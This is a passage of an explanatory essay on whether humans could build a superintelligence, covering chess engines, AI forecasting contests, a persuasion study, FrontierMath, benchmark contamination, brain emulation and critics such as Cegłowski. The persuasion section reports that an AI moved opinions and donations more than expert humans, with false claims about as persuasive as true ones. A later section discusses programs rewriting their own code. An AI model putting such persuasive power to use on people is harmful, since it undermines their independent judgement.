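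Most intellectual work isn't obviously like this. AI Impacts gives Go as an example of a task with much more room for improvement, but says it has seen no careful count of how many tasks are of each kind. People may also underestimate the room for improvement in work with many steps. Someone can be near the ceiling at every step and still be far below it on the whole job. An engineer who gets each of a hundred steps right 99% of the time finishes all hundred without an error only 37% of the time. One who gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so 90% of the time.

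### Neurons and processors

Defenders of the second premise often compare brains with computer hardware. AI Impacts quotes Carlsmith's summary of the figures in Bostrom's book. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as often. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at around 100 metres a second (Carlsmith's summary gives "some hundreds"). Light, which can carry signals between computers, travels at 300 million metres a second, about three million times as fast.

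A processor's clock can be ten million times as fast as a neuron without the computer thinking ten million times as fast as a person, because a single processor core completes only a handful of arithmetical operations per tick, while billions of neurons work at the same time. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the brain has 100 trillion connections, that each passes one signal a second, and that a computer needs one operation to imitate one signal. A core that does ten operations per tick, or 20 billion a second, would need 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, to imitate one second of brain activity.

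The ratio of component speeds would be closer to a ratio of thinking speeds if the machine worked in parallel, as a brain does. People recognise a face in about half a second. A neuron firing 200 times a second can fire only about a hundred times in that period, so the brain must recognise the face in about a hundred successive steps, with a vast number of neurons active in each. A machine with a separate two-gigahertz component for every neuron, which nobody has built, could run through a hundred steps in 50 billionths of a second.

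Estimates from real work are much more modest. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, equates half an hour of a language model's research with a week of the forecaster's own, a ratio of 80 for a 40-hour week. According to the Hindustan Times, top human forecasters can take a week to produce a forecast, while the start-up FutureSearch needs ten minutes, a ratio of 240 in working hours. These comparisons are loose, and the companies have an interest in them, but a machine that worked as well as an expert and even 80 times as fast would be formidable.

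The speed of light matters more for how large a machine could be than for how fast it could run. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in 1.5 milliseconds, and light covers 450 kilometres in the same time. A machine's parts could therefore be spread across a small country and still exchange signals as quickly as the two sides of a brain. The hardware comparison removes one possible reason for thinking that brains are the best physics allows, which is that nothing could be bigger or faster. It doesn't show that a bigger, faster machine would be more intelligent, and it might not be, since elephants have larger brains than humans but don't seem to be more intelligent.

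### How far ahead chess engines are

Chess players measure their strength with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. It converts a difference in ratings into an expected score, in which a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is *D* points ahead of her opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

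Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882, in 2014, is the highest any human has reached. The strongest engines, such as Stockfish, are rated around 3,600 on computer rating lists. A lead of about 720 points gives the engine an expected score of 98.4%, so in a hundred games Carlsen at his best could expect something like three draws and 97 defeats. About the same gap separates Carlsen at his peak from a strong club player rated about 2,160.

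Part of that gap is inferred, because engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another. In the last major match between a reigning world champion and a computer, in 2006, Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik by four points to two, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 120 points. Later engines have beaten their predecessors by wide margins, but adding those margins to the 120 assumes that an advantage over older engines carries over fully to games against people. The figure could be far off, though hardly anyone doubts that an engine would win nearly every game against a person.

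Chess has a ceiling too. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, and the top engines draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments make them begin from unbalanced ones. People had studied the modern game for about five hundred years, with large prizes for the best players in the later part of that period, and were still hundreds of rating points below what was possible. Long study by talented people is therefore poor evidence that they are near the ceiling. Forecasting and persuasion are a fairer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they made predictions about those two tasks.

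### Forecasting

Researchers first tested forecasting programs mainly by backtesting, in which a program forecasts past events, supposedly using only information available beforehand. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did about as well on the ForecastBench question set as superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, where traders bet on events, it did slightly worse than the market's odds. Combining its forecasts with the odds gave better results than the odds alone, so its forecasts contained information that the odds lacked.

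Backtests can mislead because news of the outcome may leak into the search results or the model's training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives this as its reason for doubting early claims that AI had matched superforecasters. One paper it cites found that language models told to simulate ignorance of what had happened couldn't do so convincingly. Live contests avoid this problem because nobody knows the answer yet.

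ForecastBench also runs live, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it must estimate how they would have done on later questions. It thinks the results fit parity better than a machine lead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had warned that such results can be noise. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, but by April only one did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its warning was reasonable at the time. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, which is harder to attribute to chance.

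Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, makes a better objection about the half of ForecastBench that comes from prediction markets. Entrants receive the current market price with each question. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none, including the superforecasters and the best AI system, had reliably beaten the price they were given. A program that copied the price would therefore have done about as well as anyone, so parity on these questions shows little about skill.

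Metaculus runs a cleaner test, which each season compares ten professional forecasters with the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. It combines each group's forecasts into one and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team scores 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 73%, the bots would score about −20.

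Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score for every season so far:

| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Statistically clear win for Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

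The bots would score −0.26 by giving a 60% probability to an event to which the Pros gave 60.2%. Metaculus reports that in the spring season the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

On 5 September 2026 a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a less controlled, seasonal competition with hundreds of entrants, and other bots came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and they shared a prize of only $5,000. The questions covered about four months, so the contest didn't test forecasts over several years. The forecaster who works with Preseen had already described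 such tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up so far. Machines have gone from clearly worse than a team of professionals to about level with it, and no rigorous comparison puts them clearly ahead. But human forecasters are also improving. Telling the Future notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information, so some of these comparisons are probably between AI and people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor asked for that comparison, and matching people who use AI is a better result for the machines than matching unaided people.

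It's unclear whether the draw between AI and the best human forecasters marks a ceiling. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. People therefore differ widely in skill, and it would be a coincidence if the best of them were exactly at the limit of what anyone could know. AI may also match the best humans only on the kinds of question that the contests use. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists other kinds on which nobody has shown that it does, including forecasts decades ahead and conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

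### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the audience. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the audience didn't know whether they were talking to an AI or a human. The AI persuaders were leading language models from several companies.

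The human persuaders included elite debaters. All of these debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics. Most of the groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 5.6 |
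| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points in total. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was reliably above the AI's average.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each one, whereas the AI wrote 294 words with a delay of less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to about the debaters' message length and pace, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 without these limits and 12 with them. In Bostrom's terms, this is evidence of superior speed rather than superior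 quality, since message for message the AI argued about as well as a good debater. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones, so some of the advantage isn't intellectual.

The audience's reading speed may limit this advantage. In the experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling them, from 12 to 37, added about four points. Another tripling might add four more. But the AI was already writing about 1,800 words in a typical conversation, and a typical reader would need more than 20 minutes to read three times as many. To do much better, an AI would have to choose its claims better, and these experiments don't show how much it could gain that way.

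The fourth experiment comes closest to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to an AI, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

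Giving away a few pence is a small sacrifice that many people are glad to have made, so outperforming humans at this task doesn't show that an AI could talk people into something ruinous. The format also suited the AI, because the canvassers had to type, while they usually work by voice or face to face, where tone and expression help them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their participants had volunteered for paid surveys and were talking to strangers, so a persuader whom the audience already trusts might do better.

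Most of the effect was also short-lived. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. Even so, people were clearly below the ceiling for persuasion by text message, one of the two tasks on which sceptics had expected them to be near it.

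### Mathematics and research

FrontierMath is a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best system solved about 5% of the 50 original problems when the test launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

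A score near 100% shows only that the test has become too easy to measure the machine. A good student and a great mathematician may both get full marks in a school exam, and the marks don't show how far apart they are. FrontierMath therefore has no equivalent of the 720 points in chess. A high score on it does show breadth, because the problems come from many branches of mathematics and few specialists could solve those outside their own.

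Unsolved problems have no such limit. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis (thezvi, in *AI #196*), a conjecture of 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This second-hand report of an extraordinary claim should carry little weight until mathematicians have confirmed that the formal statement is the right one. If the proof holds, a machine will have helped to solve a problem that the best mathematicians failed to solve for more than 160 years, though it would be hard to divide the credit between Claude and Alpoge.

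The first version of the proof had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. No person could follow an argument of 17.4 million lines, which seems to count against Deutsch's view that people can understand anything understandable. The shorter version counts somewhat in his favour, since it shows that an argument that had looked hopelessly complicated could be put more simply.

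Research involves more than solving problems that somebody else has posed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers aren't neutral judges of a rival attempt at their own question. Still, the results contrast sharply with those on FrontierMath. The agents did worst where success depended on an expert's judgement of the whole rather than on a checkable answer.

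### Whether the tests can be trusted

Landgrebe and Smith, who think human-level AI is impossible, argue in their 2026 paper that high benchmark scores show much less than people suppose. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems on which leading systems scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory. This is contamination, which occurs when a test's answers get into the training data.

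Contamination raises a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set, so an uncontaminated model might struggle to score much above 84%, however good it was. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the scores were unreliable, but the audit doesn't establish that they were too high overall.

Landgrebe and Smith's other evidence points more clearly to inflated scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test built partly from private code, leading models scored about 23% at its release, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems are also harder. Some commercial models could guess the wrong options that researchers had hidden in multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, some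 companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best score. If ten equally good versions each get a slightly random score, the highest score will overstate how good they are.

Landgrebe and Smith see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They accept that this doesn't make machine intelligence impossible.

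Contamination is possible only when the answers existed before the test. A chess engine's opponent chooses each move during the game, and the events in a live forecasting contest haven't happened yet. Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion in real people, which no model could have memorised. The evidence from those fields is therefore much less vulnerable to contamination than a score on a fixed list of questions. FrontierMath is a fixed list, and it also contained errors. Epoch's update of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of its problems, and Astra achieved its high score on the corrected version.

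### From many fields to one system

Superhuman results in separate fields don't show that any one machine is superhuman in all of them. A chess engine can't raise money for charity, and the programs that forecast best have special tools for finding and combining news. A collection of specialist programs could still amount to a superintelligence, but it would also need to be good at passing each problem to the right program, and having excellent specialists doesn't guarantee that.

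The gap between specialized and general systems has narrowed since Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The systems that forecast events, persuade people and solve FrontierMath problems all rely on general-purpose language models. In the persuasion experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 both argued about policy and, with different instructions, raised money for Save the Children. One kind of machine can evidently reach or pass expert level in several unrelated fields.

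We can't assume that success extends to every other field, because researchers choose which fields to test and prefer those they can score. Suppose, for illustration, that eight of 20 kinds of intellectual work are easy to score, and that machines greatly exceed people at six of those eight. If the eight were a random sample, machines would probably greatly exceed people at about 15 of the 20. But developers also use scores to train their machines, so machines may succeed at those six partly because the work is easy to score. In that case, they might greatly exceed people at none of the other 12 or at all of them, for a total of anywhere from 6 to 18.

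Machines have shown much less ability at tasks that are hard to score, such as deciding which research questions matter or running a company. This is a serious reason to doubt that present systems are close to superintelligence, but a weak reason to doubt the second premise, which is not about current machines. Human researchers differ so much in ability that the best of them are unlikely to have reached the limit of what is possible.

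If human performance were the ceiling on a task, successive machines would improve at it until they matched the best people and then stop, even as they kept getting better at everything else. This happened in noughts and crosses, but chess engines passed the world champion and went on improving for decades. Forecasting bots have only just reached the human level, so the next few seasons of Metaculus's contest will be a fair test of whether Narayanan and Kapoor were right about forecasting.

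## Whether people can build something more capable than themselves

Someone can accept that a machine could greatly exceed people and still doubt that people can build one. This doubt concerns the third premise and is the most direct form of pessimism about human potential. Some doubters think that no maker can build something more capable than itself. Others think that people will never understand intelligence well enough to build it.

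### Whether a machine can do more than its makers put in

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She still thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form.

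People have since used Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do to argue that no machine can surpass its maker. But knowing how to order a task is different from being able to do it. Someone who knows the rule for long multiplication can order a machine to multiply two numbers so long that she would die before finishing the calculation by hand. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, because a person who knows a rule doesn't automatically know everything that follows from it.

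In a 1950 Scientific American article, now republished in part as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, the mathematician Claude Shannon thought a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program. A designer who knew the machine's method could in principle apply it more deeply, but he would need weeks for a move that took the machine minutes.

Shannon's machine would win through speed and accuracy. In a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine can also have skill its designer lacks, despite the old principle that an effect can't contain more than its cause. He took natural selection as his model. A machine that tries moves from a random source and keeps those that lead to wins can find good moves that never occurred to the designer, who only has to supply the test of success.

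A machine can gain knowledge its builder lacks from the thing it is built to work on. For example, an engineer who doesn't know a lock's combination can build a device that finds it by testing all 10,000 possibilities on the lock itself.

In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered a similar worry, that each generation of machines might have to be simpler than the last because a factory is usually more complicated than its products. But living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and some of their distant descendants are far more complicated. Von Neumann concluded that there is a threshold of complexity below which automata (self-operating machines) can make only things simpler than themselves, and above which they can make copies of themselves or something more complicated.

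To show how, he described an automaton with three parts. One builds whatever a set of written instructions describes, another copies the instructions, and the third runs the other two in order and puts the copied instructions into the new machine. If the instructions describe the whole automaton, it makes a copy that can reproduce too. If they also describe another device, the offspring has that device even though the parent didn't. Later generations inherit any random change to that part of the instructions, so complexity can grow. This refutes the rule that a maker must be more complicated than its product. It doesn't show that people can make something more intelligent than themselves, because a more complicated machine isn't always more capable.

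In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that his draughts program could learn, in eight to ten hours of machine play, to play better than he did. The program looked several moves ahead and scored positions by adding up features, such as a lead in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel chose the features but didn't know the right weights. The program compared the score it first gave a position with the score it found by looking ahead, then adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to the second. It practised against a copy of itself with fixed weights, and when the learner won, the copy adopted the learner's weights.

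Samuel's checkers program never became a great player, and in 1966 it lost all eight games against two contenders for the world championship. But it only had to beat Samuel to refute the rule that people can't build something more capable than themselves.

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) concluded from game-playing machines that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations. Samuel published a refutation in which he sided with Lovelace, insisting that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He was right that every weight in his own program followed from the rules he had written and the games the machine had played, but the program had still outplayed him. Lovelace's remark can therefore be true of a machine without limiting how well it performs.

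Samuel still had to tell his program which features of a position mattered. AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI company DeepMind described in 2017, started with the rules of Go and no human games to learn from. Its neural network estimated how promising each possible move was and who was likely to win, and at first these estimates were random. Training repeated three steps:

1. The program played against itself. Before each move it explored about 1,600 lines of play, guided by the network, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first guess.
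2. It recorded the moves that the search favoured and the winner of the game.
3. The training procedure adjusted the network so that its first guesses came closer to the search's choices, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.

The improved network then made the next searches better. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, in 2016. DeepMind trained a larger version for 40 days, on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against top professionals. Nobody at DeepMind could have taught the program to play like this, because no human played so well.

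The designers did supply the rules, the search method and the layout of the network. They also had a perfect test, since the rules of Go determine who has won. Work such as running a company is hard to score, so it is less clear that people can build machines that surpass them at it. This is a serious obstacle, but it comes from the difficulty of scoring the work, not from a general law that people can't build something more capable than themselves.

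### Problems that may lie beyond human minds

Other pessimists think intelligence will always be too hard for people to understand. *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), by the philosopher Colin McGinn, gives the best-known argument that people can never solve some problems. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts could lead it to grasp that property. Rats can't grasp what an electron is, and he sees no reason to think human minds are free of such limits.

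McGinn argues that people cannot grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. They are aware of their own consciousness through introspection, but they can't learn about neurons that way. Even with the best instruments, they can observe neurons but never their link to consciousness, and any theory they infer from what they observe will contain only more concepts of the same physical kind. He believes that the explanation is natural, not miraculous, and that a different sort of mind might find it easy.

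McGinn's argument is about consciousness. Someone who wanted to use it to show that people can't build a superintelligence would need to add two claims. One is that people can't understand intelligence either. McGinn's reasoning gives little support to this claim, because it depends on consciousness being hidden from outside observers. Observers can see intellectual capability, for example by checking whether a machine has proved a theorem.

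The other claim, that people can build only what they understand, has counterexamples. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and parents produce conscious beings without having solved McGinn's problem. Landgrebe and Smith's argument that the necessary models are unobtainable relies on a similar assumption.

According to an old joke, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. This assumes that one person has to understand all of it. Thousands of engineers can design an airliner that none of them understands completely, and von Neumann's automaton shows that a machine can contain complete instructions for building itself. But having a description isn't the same as understanding it, so the joke could still be true of the brain. Deutsch, who thinks people can understand anything that can be understood, would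 reject it altogether.

### The argument from evolution

Two proposed routes to human-level AI need no theory of intelligence. One is to search for intelligent systems, as evolution did without foresight, and the other is to copy a brain. Chalmers relies on both in the first step of his argument.

The argument from evolution is that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers who know what they are looking for should be able to do it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions. In one, engineers run a program that imitates natural selection, which would work only if they had enough computing power. In the other, evolution's success is a sign that the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will solve it by some method. This second version needs a separate reason for optimism about engineers, as Shulman and Bostrom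 point out, and someone with enough of that optimism wouldn't need the argument from evolution.

Both versions also assume that evolution didn't produce intelligence by a fluke. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Either way, anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did evolve, so the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show how likely it was.

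How much this objection weakens the argument depends on disputed principles like Pereira's. The self-indication assumption favours theories with more observers, so it gives the easy scenario a boost of 10<sup>1000</sup>, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a biological question while using so little biology. The self-sampling assumption, which like Pereira's principle treats people as a random sample, gives no such boost, because every evolved observer sees that intelligence evolved, whether the scenario is easy or hard.

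Someone who accepts only the self-sampling assumption can still learn from parts of the evolutionary record that observers weren't bound to see. Humans had to have intelligent ancestors, but they could have existed without clever crows. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Octopuses use tools too, although their last common ancestor with humans, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Fairly sophisticated intelligence therefore evolved several times from that starting point. Evolving a nervous system may still have taken luck, and so may evolving whatever separates a person from a crow.

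The timing of evolution is also informative. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a model by the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson, in which a "hard step" is one that would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps in a row within a time *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>n</sup>. If the Earth stays habitable for about 5.5 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, people appeared about 80% of the way through. Among planets like Earth where intelligence evolves in time, the share on which it appears this early is then

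0.8<sup>n</sup>.

The share is 21% with seven hard steps and about one in five billion with a hundred. Earth's history could therefore contain a few hard steps, but it is very unlikely to contain hundreds.

The formula limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. Hanson compares the steps to locks that a burglar has an hour to pick by trial and error. If we hear only about the burglars who succeed, a lock that takes a million years on average will seem to take a fraction of an hour. A step with odds of 10<sup>1000</sup> to one against it would therefore leave much the same record as a merely difficult one. If the improbable step was the origin of the first cells, engineers can ignore it, because their machines run on electricity and don't need cells.

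Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-indication assumption strongly supports the argument from evolution and that the self-sampling assumption gives it mixed, perhaps moderate support. The third premise no longer depends much on that argument, because training a neural network is also a search and has produced programs that match experts in several fields. People would have been around to notice if AlphaGo Zero had failed, so the lottery objection doesn't apply to these programs.

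### Copying a brain

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes, as Rapaport does, between imitating a brain's outputs and emulating its internal workings. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably invent a memory if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, while an emulation of the writer would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

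To emulate a brain, researchers have to map its wiring, record its neurons' activity, and build a model that fits both. To map the wiring, they preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices under a microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. The table shows how far mapping and modelling have progressed. Its entries come mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues, and from announcements about flies and mice.

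| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Complete, for about ten worms | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way | Mostly single circuits |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming |
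| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | A cortex of nearly 10 million neurons, with inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 16,000 neurons, 104 of them fully checked | Tests of whether computers can handle the scale |

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, which covers the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly. According to Google's *5 amazing visuals*, the map contains more than 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a paper in *Nature*, describes another adult fly map that joins the brain to the cord.

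MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour in the male fly map at 44 years. At the same rate per neuron, a mouse brain would take about 18,500 years and a human brain about 23 million, so mapping a human brain is impractical unless software takes over nearly all the checking. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has already fallen from $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish.

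Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the report's authors, says that mapping a mouse brain could now cost $100 million, or less than $1.50 a neuron, and take five years. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that it would take up to 17 years, and that checking the map alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The essay's author once found brain emulation absurd, but now thinks readers will plausibly live to see a human brain running on a computer.

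A map of a brain's wiring is not enough to emulate it. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a complete, validated emulation of its 302 neurons. The wiring shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds or how chemicals spreading through the tissue change its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring function from structure is still an unsolved problem, and that no one knows which biological details an emulation has to include. Recording the neurons' activity would help, but researchers have recorded only about half the worm's neurons at once, and about 1% of a mouse's. Physical limits will probably prevent them from recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain at once, if not forever then for a very long time, though mapping a dead brain has no comparable limit.

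People could emulate a brain without a theory of intelligence, but they would need some theory of neurons to know which details to copy. Similarly, someone can copy a letter in a language she can't read if she knows that the ink matters and the creases in the paper don't. Neuroscientists don't yet know which details of the brain an emulation would have to include.

This matters when reading recent claims about emulation. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems has connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body and plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The brain model was based on research published in 2024, and Eon had not released the link to the body, which was the new part. The simulated mouse cortex in the table ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has 26 billion synapses, the connections between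 neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the model represents a typical one rather than a particular mouse's.

Researchers at Stanford plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that questions remain about whether this is feasible or would be useful. A model that only learned to reproduce such data would be closer to the diary-trained model than to an emulation.

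Between 1986 and 2024, the largest complete brain map grew about 460-fold, from 302 neurons to almost 140,000 in a fly. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so at the same rate of growth a human map would take about another 80 years. That date is uncertain, because two maps are too few to establish a trend and copying a brain would take more than a map. A copy that ran fast enough would be what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence. The claim is only that people may someday build a superintelligence, so even 800 years would be soon enough.

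### Unable to build it, or unable to build it well

Some pessimists about engineers think they could build a superintelligence but would build it badly. In a sceptical talk about superintelligence in Zagreb in October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave an "argument from Slavic pessimism" that sounds like a denial of the third premise. He said "We can't build anything right", not even a secure webcam.

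He doubted that people could program a machine with sound values that would survive thousands of rounds of self-modification, when its designers might get only one chance. His example was Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software, where someone exploited a design flaw to take tens of millions of dollars. But an insecure webcam still takes pictures, and the contract software worked well enough for people to trust it with their money. His argument is therefore about whether people can build a superintelligence well, not whether they can build one at all.

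Other parts of the talk support this reading. Cegłowski began with the premises he thought the case for an intelligence explosion required, and he readily accepted that minds arise from ordinary physics. He said that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and compared people to someone who has seen a cheetah and can't imagine a motorcycle. He said the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as people, and that nobody knows how to find out.

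MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, also treats this as an argument about safety in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI largely agrees with the argument and calls it a good reason not to attempt a plan that requires solving ethics on the first try. It would prefer that researchers work on machines with limited tasks, which would leave their designers room for some mistakes.

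Being pessimistic about whether people can make a system secure doesn't require being equally pessimistic about whether they can make it capable. If a machine has 1,000 parts and each has an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that it has no flaws is about one in 23,000. But it will probably have only about ten, so if it can work with up to 50 flaws, it will almost certainly work. Security often requires having no flaws, because an attacker needs only one. Capability usually doesn't, since most large programs contain bugs and still do their jobs, and most human experts make mistakes.

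Someone could therefore share all of Cegłowski's pessimism and still expect people to build a superintelligence, though she would have good reason to hope they don't try. That pessimism would count against the third premise only if a superintelligence had to be nearly flawless to work at all. Humans are the most capable general thinkers we know of, and their brains are far from flawless.

Cegłowski doubted that a machine could rapidly improve itself. He pointed out that he couldn't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and keep operating on it until he was the greatest neurosurgeon ever. An artificial mind might be as interconnected as a brain, with no single part to improve. MIRI replied that if a program finds a faster way to do its arithmetic, it can change its own code, restart and work better from then on.

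That example shows that a program could make itself faster, but not that it could keep finding improvements. The third premise doesn't require that, since people could make the improvements. Cegłowski thought that AI's successes came from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that there was little to adjust in a trained network other than by retraining it on even more. Even if he was right, people could keep building better machines this way for as long as they could supply the data and computing power.

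## Whether computation, energy and research effort would suffice

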